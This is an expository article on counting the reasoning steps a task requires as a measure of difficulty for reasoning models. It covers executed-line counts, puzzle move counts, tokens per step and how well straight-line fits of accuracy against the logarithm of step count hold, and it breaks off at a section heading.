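# Counting the reasoning steps a task requires: step counts as a measure of difficulty for reasoning models

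## Reasoning steps and task difficulty: the basics

Some evaluations of AI language models measure a task's difficulty by the number of elementary steps it requires. A running sum is about the simplest case. An evaluator gives a model a dictionary that pairs words with whole numbers (say "plant" with 31, "chair" with −12 and "stone" with 58) and then a list of words from it. The model must look up each word's number, add it to the total so far, and state the total at the end. For the list "plant", "chair", "stone", the running total is 31, then 19, then 77. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses a task of this kind, with five-letter English words and values between −99 and 99.

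The task gets no harder to understand as the list grows. Each word adds one round of look-up and addition, so the evaluator sets the number of rounds by choosing the list's length before testing any model. She can then plot how often a model gets the total right against the length of the list and examine the shape of the curve. Researchers have studied the same relationship in puzzles, programs and mathematics problems, where it is much less obvious what counts as a step. They disagree about whether the number of steps predicts failure on these tasks and, if it does, what rule relates the two.

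The models discussed here are mostly reasoning models, which are language models that developers have trained to write out intermediate work before they answer, usually by rewarding correct final answers. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 were early examples. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A short, common word is usually one token, while a rare word is usually several. The intermediate text is called the reasoning trace, and the tokens in it are called reasoning tokens. In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) prefer the neutral name "intermediate tokens", because readers who see the trace described as thinking may assume that a longer trace means more work on the problem.

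Accuracy is the share of attempts that end in the correct final answer. In the running sum, one uncorrected slip usually makes the total wrong, so accuracy on a thousand-word list is roughly the share of attempts with no uncorrected slip. On other tasks, a correct answer is weaker evidence that the model worked through the steps correctly. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that a model can also reach a correct answer by recalling a memorised text or by picking the option that best fits the wording of the question.

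### Why fix the scale in advance

People can grade difficulty by school grade level or expert rating, but annotators disagree, and Jung and Jung (2025), in *Reasoning Steps as Curriculum*, add that no one can label the millions of examples that training a model requires. These labels also measure difficulty for people, which can differ from difficulty for models. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) note in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* that language models can struggle with tasks that people find easy, such as counting. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) describes questions that are hard for people but trivial for models.

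Difficulty can instead be defined by how often the models themselves fail. *Attention-Aligned Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2025) defines the complexity of a question as 1 minus the accuracy on it, averaged over all the models under evaluation. If three models get a question right in 90%, 60% and 30% of attempts, their average is 60%, so the complexity is 0.4. This number can be used to sort questions by how these three models did, but it cannot help explain why they did badly. A plot of average accuracy against this complexity is always a perfect straight line, because complexity is just 1 minus that accuracy. Jung and Jung see a similar circularity in training, where developers use a model's current errors to judge which examples are hard, and then use that judgement to choose what to train it on next.

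A raw failure rate also depends on who sat the test. The same question looks hard if the pool holds mostly weak models and easy if it holds strong ones. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, therefore use item response theory, a method from educational testing that assigns each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty b, and estimates both together from the answers:

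P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

A model of ability 2 then has a 73% chance on a question of difficulty 1 and a 27% chance on a question of difficulty 3. This improves on the raw rate, but the difficulties are still estimated from the models' answers. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, object that such parameters depend strongly on which systems and benchmarks were used to estimate them. They prefer to rate a task's demands from the task itself, using written rubrics.

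Kordi and colleagues argue instead that difficulty for models should be measured from the results of many models, because human ratings or counts of reasoning steps may miss it. They derived their scores from thousands of models and checked them on a family of models outside that pool. This removes the circularity in its strict form, since the model under test no longer helps set its own scale. But the scores only rank questions by how well models tend to do on them, so they don't explain why accuracy falls. Explaining that requires comparing accuracy with a separate measure, such as a step count. Because a step count could turn out to be unrelated to accuracy, finding a relation would be informative.

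The idea is older than reasoning models. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (Hernández-Orallo, 2015) proposed a formal definition of difficulty as the logarithm of the number of computational steps needed to find an acceptable way of doing the task, including the steps spent trying out and checking candidate methods. This definition doesn't depend on how any population of test-takers performs. Recent evaluators tend to count only the steps of carrying out a known method. *LongReasonArena* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2025), for instance, counts the program lines that a known solution executes. The two notions hardly differ for the running sum, but for a puzzle whose method is hard to find, the narrower count leaves out the search for a method, which may be most of the work.

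A more basic objection is that a longer task need not be harder in the sense people usually care about. Zhou and colleagues give the example of ten simple additions marked as a single exercise, with credit only if all ten are right. The exercise is harder than one addition but demands no more skill with quantities. They call this amalgamation, and they rate a task's volume separately from the reasoning it demands. The running sum is almost pure amalgamation. Sinha and colleagues chose it partly because the evaluator supplies both the facts and the plan, so a failure reflects execution, the carrying out of steps already laid down. This makes it a sensible test of whether a model will finish long work without a mistake, but probably not of how clever the model is.

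### Required steps and steps taken

"Number of reasoning steps" can mean either the steps a task requires or the steps a model takes. Required steps are the elementary operations a task needs, estimated without looking at the model under test. Steps taken are the operations a model writes out in its trace, usually measured in tokens or lines. For example, a running sum over a thousand words requires a thousand rounds of look-up and addition. One model might write a thousand short lines, another might write two thousand because it goes through the list twice to check itself, and a third might add up the first fifty words and guess the rest. The number of required steps is the same in all three cases.

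Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws*, define both formally. The complexity of a question, κ, is the smallest number of primitive steps in any valid solution, where a primitive step is one move of a fixed idealised computer (a Turing machine). The reasoning compute, C, is the average number of reasoning tokens a given model generates over repeated attempts at the question. Unlike κ, C depends on the model as well as the question. Zhang and colleagues hypothesise that for an ideal reasoning model, C grows in proportion to κ. If real models behaved this way, it would matter little which measure an evaluator used.

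In general, nobody can compute κ, because showing that a solution is the shortest would require searching a space of alternatives that may be exponentially large. Evaluators therefore count the steps of a reference solution, a known correct program or procedure, and this count can be far above the minimum. For example, a program that adds the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 one at a time performs a thousand additions, but the formula n(n + 1)/2 gives the same answer, 500,500, in three operations. For a model that knows the formula, the count of a thousand has little to do with the work required.

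Some measures fall between steps required and steps taken. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) defines difficulty as the length of the shortest opening part of a model's own trace that is enough for that model to answer correctly. This removes needless repetition, but the result still varies from model to model, so it is a trimmed version of steps taken. Jung and Jung count the steps in a strong "teacher" model's trace and use the count to order training examples for a weaker "student" model. The count serves as an estimate of the steps the student requires, but it also records the steps the teacher took, including any verbosity.

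Much of the disagreement in this subject comes from confusing the steps a task requires with the steps a model takes. Trace length measures steps taken, so a finding that accuracy falls as traces get longer has at least two explanations. The tasks with long traces may have needed more work, or the model may have strayed from the problem and written more on tasks where it was already failing. The second explanation doesn't apply to a finding that accuracy falls as required steps rise, because what the model writes doesn't affect that count. Such a finding still doesn't show whether the model carried out the counted steps.

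### Reading accuracy against a logarithm

Required steps can range from a few dozen to a million, and an ordinary axis is of little use over that range because it crowds the smaller counts near zero. On an axis that runs evenly from 0 to 10,000, 100 steps is 1% of the way along and 1,000 steps is 10%. A logarithmic axis gives equal space to equal ratios, so each tenfold increase, called a decade, takes up the same length. The base-10 logarithms of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 are 2, 3 and 4, so their marks are evenly spaced, and the point halfway between 100 and 1,000 is about 316.

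On such an axis one can state the slope of a straight line in percentage points per decade. Take an invented model that scores 80% at 100 steps, 60% at 1,000 and 40% at 10,000. Its slope is −20 points per decade, and its accuracy A after n required steps follows

A = 120 − 20 × log₁₀(n)

The first 20-point loss comes with 900 extra steps, and the second with 9,000. A straight line against the logarithm of the step count therefore means that each added step lowers accuracy by less as tasks get longer. This line reaches 100% at 10 steps and 0% at a million, and it gives impossible values beyond those points, so at best it describes a middle range.

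On a logarithmic axis, changing the unit of counting shifts the curve without changing its shape, as long as every count changes by the same factor. If the evaluator of the running sum counts a look-up and an addition as two steps instead of one, every count doubles and the curve moves right by 0.3 of a decade. But if some tasks need two operations per counted step and others fifty, counting operations instead moves the points by different amounts and can change the curve's shape.

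R-squared, the usual measure of how closely a line fits the points, is the share of the variation in accuracy that the line accounts for. To compute it, one divides the sum of the squared residuals (the vertical distances between the points and the line) by the sum of the squared differences between each point's accuracy and the average accuracy, then subtracts the result from 1. R-squared is 1 when every point lies on the line and 0 when the line fits no better than a flat line at the average accuracy.

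A high R-squared does not show that the relation is a straight line. Suppose a model's accuracy halves with every thousand steps, which gives a curve when accuracy is plotted against the logarithm of the step count. The model scores 93%, 80%, 50% and 11% at 100, 316, 1,000 and 3,162 steps. The best straight line through these four points on that plot has an R-squared of 0.96, but at 10,000 steps it gives an accuracy of about −10%, where the true value is 0.1%. MathWorks' *R-squared. Is Bigger Better?* (2024) warns against using R-squared to justify extrapolation or to prefer one model of the data to another.

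The residuals are more informative. In the example they are −7, +8, +5 and −6 points, which form an arch. If the line were right, chance alone would not keep producing that shape. *How can I assess the sufficiency of the functional part*, a page in NIST's statistics handbook, treats residual plots as the main check on the form of a curve, and any systematic pattern in them as a sign that the form needs work. When there are several candidate curves, *An evaluation of R2 as an inadequate measure for nonlinear models* recommends fitting them all and comparing them by information criteria, which are scores that favor a close fit and penalize each adjustable parameter.

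### Four views and what divides them

The first view, which Ding and colleagues draw from their benchmark, is that accuracy falls linearly with the logarithm of the number of required steps. The second is that every step carries some risk of error, so accuracy falls by a constant factor with each added step (geometric decay). On this view, a model that gets each step right with probability p completes n steps with probability pⁿ. The third, which *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) defends using puzzles, is that accuracy holds until complexity reaches a certain level and then collapses to near zero. The fourth is that the number of steps is a poor guide to difficulty because other factors, such as how closely a task resembles the model's training data, matter more.

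People who hold these views can disagree about the same data simply because they count different things. One of the puzzles is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 10 disks need 1,023 and 11 need 2,047. A plot of accuracy against the number of disks is therefore very nearly a plot of accuracy against the logarithm of the minimum number of moves.

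It is hard to choose between the curves by eye. The model whose accuracy halves every thousand steps scores 93% at 100 steps, 50% at 1,000 and 0.1% at 10,000. With the number of steps on a logarithmic axis, this looks much like a collapse, although each step adds the same small chance of error.

A curve found for one model may not hold for others. If performance declines more steeply for some models than for others but the curves have the same form, the step count would seem to capture something about the tasks. But if one model does worse on long searches and another does worse on long sums, no single count can rank the tasks correctly by difficulty for both.

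Models may not take the steps that evaluators count. If evaluators count 100,000 steps in a task and a model answers it correctly with a trace of 20,000 tokens, the model cannot have written out every step of the reference solution. It may have found a shorter method, guessed, or done part of the work without writing it down.

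## How required steps are counted

The ideal count of required steps would be the complexity κ that Zhang and colleagues define, the fewest primitive steps in any valid solution. Their formal definition uses a verifier, v, which takes a question x and a sequence of steps τ and returns 1 if τ is a valid solution to x and 0 if it isn't. With ℓ(τ) for the number of steps in τ,

κ(x) = min { ℓ(τ) : v(x, τ) = 1 }

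and κ is infinite if the question has no valid solution.

The step count depends heavily on what the verifier accepts. If it accepted any sequence that ends in the right answer, the shortest one would just print the answer. Adding the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 would then take about six steps, one for each digit of 500,500, and so would every other question with a six-digit answer. The verifier therefore has to require steps that establish the answer, but the definition doesn't specify how much they must establish.

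Even with a verifier, finding the minimum number of steps is usually infeasible, because it requires ruling out every shorter sequence. With only two choices at each step, there are about 10¹⁵ sequences shorter than 50 steps and about 10³⁰ shorter than 100. A proof can sometimes rule them all out at once, but there is no general method for finding such proofs, and for many textbook problems computer scientists still don't know how fast the best possible algorithm is.

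Zhang and colleagues got around this by building questions they could rank by complexity without knowing the exact complexity of each. They wrote 40 seed questions in mathematics, science, language and code, and made 30 variants of each. One seed question starts from a small table of numbers and gives a rule for updating it, and variant N asks for the table after N updates. They also checked the questions by hand for repeating patterns. If the table returned to its starting state after every six updates, for example, variant 30 would have the same answer as no updates at all. This design can test whether accuracy falls as a question gets longer, but it can't place a table question and a language question on one scale. Evaluators who want a common scale have to count something other than κ.

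### Executed lines

Ding and colleagues count how many lines of a known correct program run on a given input. Python makes this easy. Its function `sys.settrace` lets a user register a second function, which Python then calls every time it is about to run a line. If the registered function adds 1 to a counter at each call, the counter holds the number of executed lines when the program ends. Repetitions count, so a three-line block in a loop that runs ten times contributes 30. The following program adds up a list of numbers:

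```python
def add_up(numbers):
    total = 0
    for x in numbers:
        total = total + x
    return total
```

For a list of three numbers, the count is 9. The first line of the body runs once, the loop header four times (once for each number and once more to find that none are left), the addition three times and the last line once. For n numbers the count is 2n + 3, so a list of 1,000 numbers gives 2,003.

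The problems and reference solutions in LongReasonArena come from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. For each problem, the language model GPT-5 wrote a generator, a program that produces random inputs. Ding and colleagues kept a generator only if it produced ten valid inputs in a row and those inputs together caused more than 90% of the solution's lines to run. Without the second condition, a generator could pass even if the solution stopped early on every input. In one such case, every random grid blocked the path at the first square, so the solution immediately returned "impossible". About 94% of the problems passed. The team then generated 100 inputs for each problem and counted the steps separately for each one.

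This procedure is exact and takes little compute, and the count does not depend on the models under test. Its weakness is that it counts all lines equally, although one line may set a variable to zero while another evaluates a long formula. In *What I cannot execute, I do not understand*, Armengol-Estapé, Carbonneaux and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict a program's state either after each line or after each bytecode instruction. Bytecode is the set of smaller commands that Python translates a program into before running it. On CruxEval, a collection of short Python functions, executions averaged 8.3 lines or 38.8 instructions. On a set of longer functions with nested loops, they averaged 73.8 lines or 351.3 instructions.

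The ratio is about 4.7 in the first case and 4.8 in the second. Judging by these averages, counting instructions would therefore shift an accuracy curve to the right by about two thirds of a decade without changing its shape. The ratio for a single program may be far from the average, though, and both measures count a call to a built-in function as one small unit, however much work the function does.

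### Moves and operations

For a few puzzles, mathematicians know the minimum number of moves exactly. In the Tower of Hanoi with n disks, the player must move the largest disk at some point, and she can do this only when the other n − 1 disks are all on the spare peg. So she has to move those n − 1 disks to the spare peg, move the largest disk, and then move the n − 1 disks on top of it. If M(n) is the fewest moves for n disks, then M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1. Since one disk takes one move, M(n) = 2ⁿ − 1, which is 31 moves for five disks.

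For most puzzles, a computer has to find the shortest solution by search. In the eight-puzzle, the player slides eight numbered tiles around a 3 × 3 frame with one empty cell until they are in order. A program can list every position one move from the start, then every position two moves away, and so on until it reaches the goal, because only 181,440 positions are reachable. The resulting move count measures the length of the solution but not the work of finding it. The starting positions farthest from the goal need 31 moves, the same number as a Tower of Hanoi with five disks. But anyone who knows the rule for the tower can write out its moves without looking ahead, and no comparably simple rule gives the shortest solution to the eight-puzzle.

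Evaluators who generate their own tasks can build the step count into them. *GSM-∞* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) generates school arithmetic problems from a graph whose nodes are quantities and whose arrows show which quantities determine which others. The program picks a quantity to ask about, follows the arrows back to everything that quantity depends on, and counts the operations needed to calculate it. Suppose tomatoes cost 1 dollar, eggs cost twice as much as tomatoes, and cheese costs 3 dollars more than eggs. Finding the price of cheese takes two operations. If the problem adds that bread costs 4 dollars more than eggs, the text gets longer but the count stays at two, because the price of cheese doesn't depend on the price of bread. *GSM-∞* adds such irrelevant facts to vary the length of the text separately from the number of operations.

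The researchers generated their own problems partly because existing ones are too short. Problems in GSM8K, the popular collection of school math problems that they imitate, take 2 to 12 operations, mostly 3 or 4, and too few are near the top of that range to measure accuracy there. Some operations in the generated problems are implicit. For example, if Mary earns 20 dollars in the morning and 25 in the afternoon, the reader has to infer that her earnings for the day are the sum.

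Problems with the same operation count can still differ in difficulty. Zhou, Liu and colleagues also made reversed problems, which give a total and ask for one of its parts. They tested the same number of forward and reversed problems at each operation count, and on the medium set 17 of 18 models did worse overall on the reversed ones.

In *L0-Reasoning Bench* (Sun, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025), the tasks are generated programs, restricted so that all lines are about equally easy. The only operations on numbers are addition, subtraction and equality tests, and no line may contain a long expression. The model has to write out the whole execution, giving the number of each executed line and the new value of any variable the line changes. An answer is correct only if every step matches. The four groups of tasks average 13, 80, 164 and 246 steps per execution.

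This design rules out most shortcuts, since a model can't give a correct answer without listing every required step. Sun (2025), in *An empirical study on the limitation of Transformers in program trace generation*, makes the steps even more uniform by limiting arithmetic to adding or subtracting 1. These restrictions reduce variety. Ding and colleagues object that L0-Bench, which excludes multiplication, remainders and "less than", cannot imitate more complex kinds of reasoning such as backtracking, where a solver abandons one approach and returns to an earlier choice. That seems a fair criticism if the aim is to cover many kinds of algorithm, but uniform steps are a considerable advantage for finding out how accuracy depends on the number of steps.

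### Work done by a search program

When the hard part of a task is finding the solution, evaluators can count the operations of a program that searches for it. Palod and colleagues trained models on mazes in a 30 × 30 grid and defined a maze's difficulty as the number of operations the search algorithm A* needs to solve it. A* keeps a list of cells it could visit next. It scores each cell as the number of moves from the start plus an estimate of the moves remaining, which here is the horizontal plus the vertical distance to the goal, ignoring walls. It then takes the cell with the lowest score off the list, adds that cell's open neighbours, and repeats until it reaches the goal. Adding a cell to the list counts as one operation, as does removing one.

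Unlike the length of the path, this count rises when the search explores dead ends. It also depends on details unrelated to the maze, such as how A* breaks ties. On an empty grid with the start and goal in opposite corners, every cell lies on some shortest path, so every cell has a score of 58. If A* breaks ties in favor of cells nearer the goal, it adds about 115 cells to the list and takes about 60 from it, for a total of about 175 operations. If it favors cells nearer the start, it adds all 900 cells and takes nearly all of them, for a total of about 1,800 operations, roughly 10 times as many.

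For logic puzzles, a constraint solver, a program that looks for values that satisfy a set of rules, gives a similar count. In a puzzle about who lives in which house, the solver first draws the conclusions that follow directly from the clues. When it runs out of these, it guesses, for example, that the baker lives in the first house, and works out the consequences. If they contradict a clue, the solver records a conflict, goes back and rules out the guess. The number of conflicts measures how much trial and error this solver needed. A puzzle that can be solved by direct deduction alone scores zero, however long the chain of deductions. The count for the same puzzle can also vary between solvers because they differ in what they guess first.

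### Steps in a written solution

For the many questions that come with no program or solver to run, a person or a strong model can write a solution and divide it into steps. Jung and Jung propose using their teacher model for this, prompted to number its steps. A simple script would count the numbers, and people would check a sample. They would sort the questions into groups of 1–3, 4–6, and 7 or more steps.

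No standard rule sets how much belongs in one step. To solve 2x + 6 = 14, one teacher might write "subtract 6 and divide by 2" as a single step, while another might subtract 6, divide by 2, and check the answer in three separate steps. A person who marks the steps faces the same choice. Jung and Jung expect explicit numbering to make different teachers' counts agree, but their paper is a proposal and reports no test of this.

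A proposed correction for wordy teachers divides the number of steps by the logarithm of the trace's length in tokens. A solution with four steps in 100 tokens then scores about 50% higher than one with four steps in 1,000 tokens. This is sensible if the extra words are padding, but if the steps in the longer solution are harder to carry out, the correction makes the harder question look easier.

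### From lines to tokens

Comparing a line count with the length of a reasoning trace requires an estimate of how many tokens each line takes. Ding and colleagues estimate that executing a line, such as a comparison or a calculation, typically takes at least 10 tokens. On that assumption, a task of 100,000 lines needs at least a million tokens of reasoning. They sort their tasks into three levels by line count and label the levels as approximately 1,000, 100,000 and 1 million tokens. The table compares these labels with the token counts implied by the 10-token minimum.

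| Level | Executed lines | Tokens at 10 per line | Median task | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 to 10,000 | 1,000 to 100,000 | 1,197 lines, about 12,000 tokens | about 1,000 tokens |
| 2 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 100,000 to 1 million | 30,683 lines, about 307,000 tokens | about 100,000 tokens |
| 3 | 100,000 to 1 million | 1 million to 10 million | 183,628 lines, about 1.8 million tokens | about 1 million tokens |

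The labels match only the bottom of each range. This matters most at Level 1, which covers a hundredfold range and whose typical task needs about 12 times the number of tokens on the label.

The choice of 10 only shifts an accuracy curve by a factor of ten in length, but it matters for claims about absolute length, such as Ding and colleagues' claim that Levels 2 and 3 require far more than existing reasoning models can do.

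In L0-Bench, which tests how well models simulate programs, the correct answers are about as terse as a written execution can be, and they average roughly 8 to 13 tokens per step. Sun's version, which has a special vocabulary of only 176 tokens, uses 10 to 12. A model that writes only the line number and the new value therefore needs about ten tokens per line.

Reasoning models often write more than the steps a task requires. The average task in L0-Bench has about 126 steps. A 70-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1 wrote an average of 1,365 reasoning tokens before answering, or about 11 per step. QwQ-32B, a smaller reasoning model from Alibaba, wrote more than 6,000, or nearly 50 per step. These counts exclude the answer, which lists all the steps again.

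Reasoning in ordinary language seems to take even more tokens. *CWM* (2025) describes a model that Meta trained to predict what programs do, line by line. On the CruxEval functions, it averaged 497 tokens when it wrote a formal trace and 1,164 when it reasoned in ordinary language, but its accuracy was higher with ordinary language (about 94%, against 88%). The models that Armengol-Estapé and colleagues trained to follow every line averaged between 8 and 12 lines on functions from the same collection. Combining the two papers gives roughly 40 to 60 tokens per line for the formal trace and 100 to 140 for ordinary language. These rough figures are probably too high for long programs, because with such short functions much of the text is used to read the code and state the result.

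The number of tokens per line can also vary within a single task. In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026) had a language model turn formal traces into plain explanations for use as training data. One explanation, of a loop over a list that contains a 1 followed by five zeros, describes the first two rounds in detail and covers the other three together as repeats. An explanation for 500 zeros could be nearly as short, which would bring the tokens per line close to zero. Other lines take far more than 10 tokens. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers takes one line of Python but a hundred single-digit products by hand, and Maimon and colleagues name such calculations as the main limitation of simulating programs with a language model.

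Models can also learn to skip lines when tracing a program. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues trained one model to predict a program's state one line ahead and another to jump up to ten lines ahead. They tested both on a program that takes a whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds 1 if it is odd, and counts the rounds until it reaches 1. Both models were right for eight of nine starting numbers, but the one that could jump used 39% as many steps. On CruxEval, jumping reduced the average number of steps from 8.3 to 2.9 and accuracy from 73% to 61%. So "at least 10 tokens per line" is not a strict minimum, although going below it may reduce accuracy somewhat.

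Properly calibrating the number of tokens per executed line would take a separate experiment, in which a model works through programs whose executed line counts span several orders of magnitude. The experiment would keep only attempts whose intermediate values match the real execution. Plotting tokens against executed lines would separate the fixed overhead from the tokens each extra line adds. For example, if a model uses 900 tokens on a 50-line execution and 6,300 on a 500-line one, the extra 450 lines add 5,400 tokens, or 12 each, which leaves 300 tokens of overhead. Dividing tokens by lines would give 18 for the first program and 12.6 for the second.

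The published figures for L0-Bench allow a crude version of this calculation. The longest group of tasks takes 233 more steps than the shortest, and its correct answers are about 3,000 tokens longer, or about 13 tokens per step. This average doesn't establish the minimum number of tokens a model needs per step. To find that minimum, one would have to lower the model's token limit until its accuracy began to drop, and do so separately for each model and each kind of operation.

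### One task, several counts

A line count depends on the program as well as on the task. Consider the problem of finding the two numbers in a list of 1,000 that add up to a given target. The most obvious program checks every pair:

```python
def find(nums, target):
    for i in range(len(nums)):
        for j in range(i + 1, len(nums)):
            if nums[i] + nums[j] == target:
                return nums[i], nums[j]
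```

In the worst case, the matching numbers are the last two in the list, so the program checks all 499,500 pairs. Each check runs two lines, the header of the inner loop and the comparison. The remaining overhead brings the total to 1,000,998 lines.

A better program remembers the numbers that it has already passed:

```python
def find(nums, target):
    seen = set()
    for x in nums:
        if target - x in seen:
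            return target - x, x
        seen.add(x)
```

For each number x, this program checks whether the number that would complete the sum has already appeared. Python stores a set as a lookup table, so the check is quick no matter how many numbers the set holds, and the program goes through the list only once. It executes 3,001 lines on the same input.

The two programs solve the same task and give the same answer, but their step counts differ by a factor of about 300. By the thresholds of LongReasonArena, the second program makes this a Level 1 task that needs about 30,000 tokens. The first puts it just past the top of Level 3, at about 10 million. If a model's accuracy falls by 20 points for each tenfold increase in the count, the choice of program changes its predicted score by 50 points. Ding and colleagues use the second kind of program as their reference solution for this problem.

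Smaller differences in coding style also affect the count. The next table gives worst-case counts for six correct programs, except for the last count, which is for a list in random order.

| Program | Executed lines | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Check every pair | 1,000,998 | above 3 |
| Check every pair, with the addition on its own line | 1,500,498 | above 3 |
| Remember earlier numbers in a set | 3,001 | 1 |
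| Remember earlier numbers in a list | 3,001 | 1 |
| Sort with Python's built-in function, then work inward from both ends | about 5,000 | 1 |
| Sort with a hand-written insertion sort, then work inward from both ends | about 760,000 | 3 |

The second program does what the first does, but writing the sum and the comparison on separate lines adds half a million to the count. The fourth program differs from the third only in keeping the earlier numbers in a list. Python has to search a list item by item, so over the whole run it makes 499,500 comparisons, as many as the program that checks every pair. All of them happen inside the line that contains `in`, which the tracer counts 1,000 times.

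The last two programs sort the numbers and then add the smallest to the largest. If the sum is too small, they replace the smaller number with the next one up, and if it is too large, they replace the larger number with the next one down. Sorting 1,000 shuffled numbers by comparing them takes at least about 8,500 comparisons. One program uses Python's built-in sort, which is written in C, where the tracer can't follow it, so all this work counts as one line. The other uses an insertion sort, which takes each number in turn and shifts it into place among the earlier ones. This is slower, and because it is written in Python, the tracer counts every shift.

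Armengol-Estapé and colleagues met this problem when they collected executions with the same tracing function. They ignored whatever happens inside C functions because they had no source code for it. They also had to switch off tracing for any Python code that a C function calls. For example, a program can give the built-in sort a small Python function that determines what to sort by. Tracing this function would add at least one line for each item in the list, so the count also depends on the tracer's settings.

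Step counts leave out the work done inside built-in functions, but that work can still be hard for the model. On CruxEval, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues found that most of their models' errors came from picking out characters in a string by position or from basic string manipulation, including predicting what Python's built-in string functions return. Counting bytecode instructions instead of lines still misses this work, because bytecode doesn't break a call to a built-in function into smaller steps.

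How much work a step takes a computer is a poor guide to how hard it is for a language model. Looking up a number in a set takes a computer almost no work. Ding and colleagues examined QwQ's reasoning on the two-number problem and found that 98% of its equations were correct, but that it failed mainly at looking things up. It would work out which number it needed but fail to find it earlier in the list, or it would find the right pair and give the wrong positions. It failed completely on lists of 1,000 numbers, although the count of about 3,000 lines makes this a Level 1 task and QwQ solved 56% of Level 1 tasks overall.

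A model may also answer without following any program. Ding and colleagues give the example of finding every group of three numbers in a list that adds up to zero. If there is no such group, the reference solution still has to search the whole list, but a model can try a few combinations and guess that there is none. To remove problems with easy shortcuts, they generated five Level 3 inputs for each problem and dropped the problem if either GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.5 solved all five. This probably removes many lucky guesses, but it makes the selection of problems depend on two of the models being tested. It also lowers those two models' scores, particularly at Level 3, because it discards problems they solved at that level.

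An evaluator can make the count depend less on a single program by writing several correct ones and taking the lowest count, since each program's line count is an upper limit on the number of lines required. She would first have to decide which operations count as one step, as Sun, Hsieh and colleagues do when they restrict what a line of their programs may contain. Otherwise, the lowest count would tend to come from whichever program does the most work inside built-in calls.

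## First view: accuracy falls in a straight line against the logarithm of steps

Ding and colleagues found that the average accuracy of reasoning models on LongReasonArena closely follows the number of executed lines. Each tenfold increase in lines lowers a model's accuracy by roughly the same number of percentage points. The count is crude, since one line can involve a lot of work, but they conclude that it is an effective proxy for difficulty and that the trend is a general property of reasoning models.

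### From LeetCode problems to test questions

Ding and colleagues first posted the benchmark in August 2025 and have since revised it with newer models. They used LeetCode's topic tags to remove problems that test programming technique or that a language model can't sensibly simulate, such as those about databases, random behavior or several processes running at once. They also dropped problems with decimal numbers, where rounding could make a correct answer look wrong. They took extra inputs from problems that rely on backtracking or on a growing store of intermediate results, because they consider these methods the core of long reasoning.

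A language model then wrote the input generators, which had to pass the validity and coverage tests described earlier. The prompt specified that list sizes and other lengths be spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that a list of 10 to 100 items is as likely as one of 100 to 1,000. On a linear scale, about 90% of lists would fall in the longest tenfold range, leaving few short tasks to test.

The researchers sorted the inputs into the three levels by the number of lines executed. They discarded inputs longer than 32,000 tokens so that the main challenge would be reasoning rather than reading. For the first version, they also had a model write the simplest program that might guess each answer, with a preference for "no solution", and removed every input on which the guess was right.

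The tested model receives the problem and one input, and is told to calculate the answer step by step instead of replying with code. A program compares the model's answer with the correct one, which comes from running the reference solution, and ignores order if the problem allows results in any order. An answer in the wrong format counts as wrong.

### How good the fits are

In the revised version, R-squared is 0.966 for o3, 0.964 for both GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and 0.930 for QwQ. In the first version, it was 0.981 for o1, 0.946 for QwQ, 0.928 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.914 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The fit therefore stayed close when most of the models and some of the tasks changed.

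These R-squared values must describe averages over groups of tasks. Suppose a model's accuracy fell in a perfect line from 100% to 0%, with tasks spread evenly along it. Each single answer would still be either right or wrong, so the points would lie far from the line, and R-squared would be only 1/3. The high values show that average accuracy tracks the step count, but of two tasks with 5,000 lines each, one could still be easy for the model and the other hopeless.

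The best evidence for the first view is how slowly accuracy falls on long tasks. In the first version, o1 solved 59% of Level 1 tasks, which had a median of 1,444 lines, and 30% of Level 2 tasks, which had a median of 31,592, about 22 times as many. If every line carried the same risk of error and any error made the answer wrong, o1's accuracy at Level 2 would be about 0.59²², or 0.001%. This calculation is rough because it uses medians to represent whole levels, but that can't explain the gap between 0.001% and 30%.

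But the models probably didn't execute most of these lines. In the first version, QwQ could write at most 32,000 tokens, enough for 3,200 lines at 10 tokens each. Every Level 2 task takes at least 10,000 lines, yet QwQ solved 20% of them. It must have found shorter methods, guessed, or compressed the work far below 10 tokens per line. Ding and colleagues accept that models sometimes guess or use a different strategy, but they consider the count a good enough approximation on average. Beyond a few thousand lines, the curve may instead reflect how often a task can be solved by a shortcut, since tasks with longer executions may have fewer shortcuts.

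Inputs also get longer as the number of lines rises. In the first version, the median input was 64 tokens at Level 1, 524 at Level 2 and 1,983 at Level 3. Ding and colleagues plotted accuracy against input length and found that it changed little up to about 100 tokens, then dropped sharply. They fitted a line only to the step count, so the fit can't show how much of the decline is due to more steps and how much to longer inputs. Comparing tasks with equal input lengths but different step counts would help separate the two.

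Average accuracy across a benchmark can fall in a straight line even if accuracy on each problem drops abruptly from 100% to zero. For example, a model might always solve a given problem up to some number of lines and always fail beyond it. If these limits are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 100 and a million lines, the model's average accuracy will be 75% at 1,000 lines, 50% at 10,000 and 25% at 100,000. The slope would depend on which problems the evaluators had chosen.

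### Two Sum

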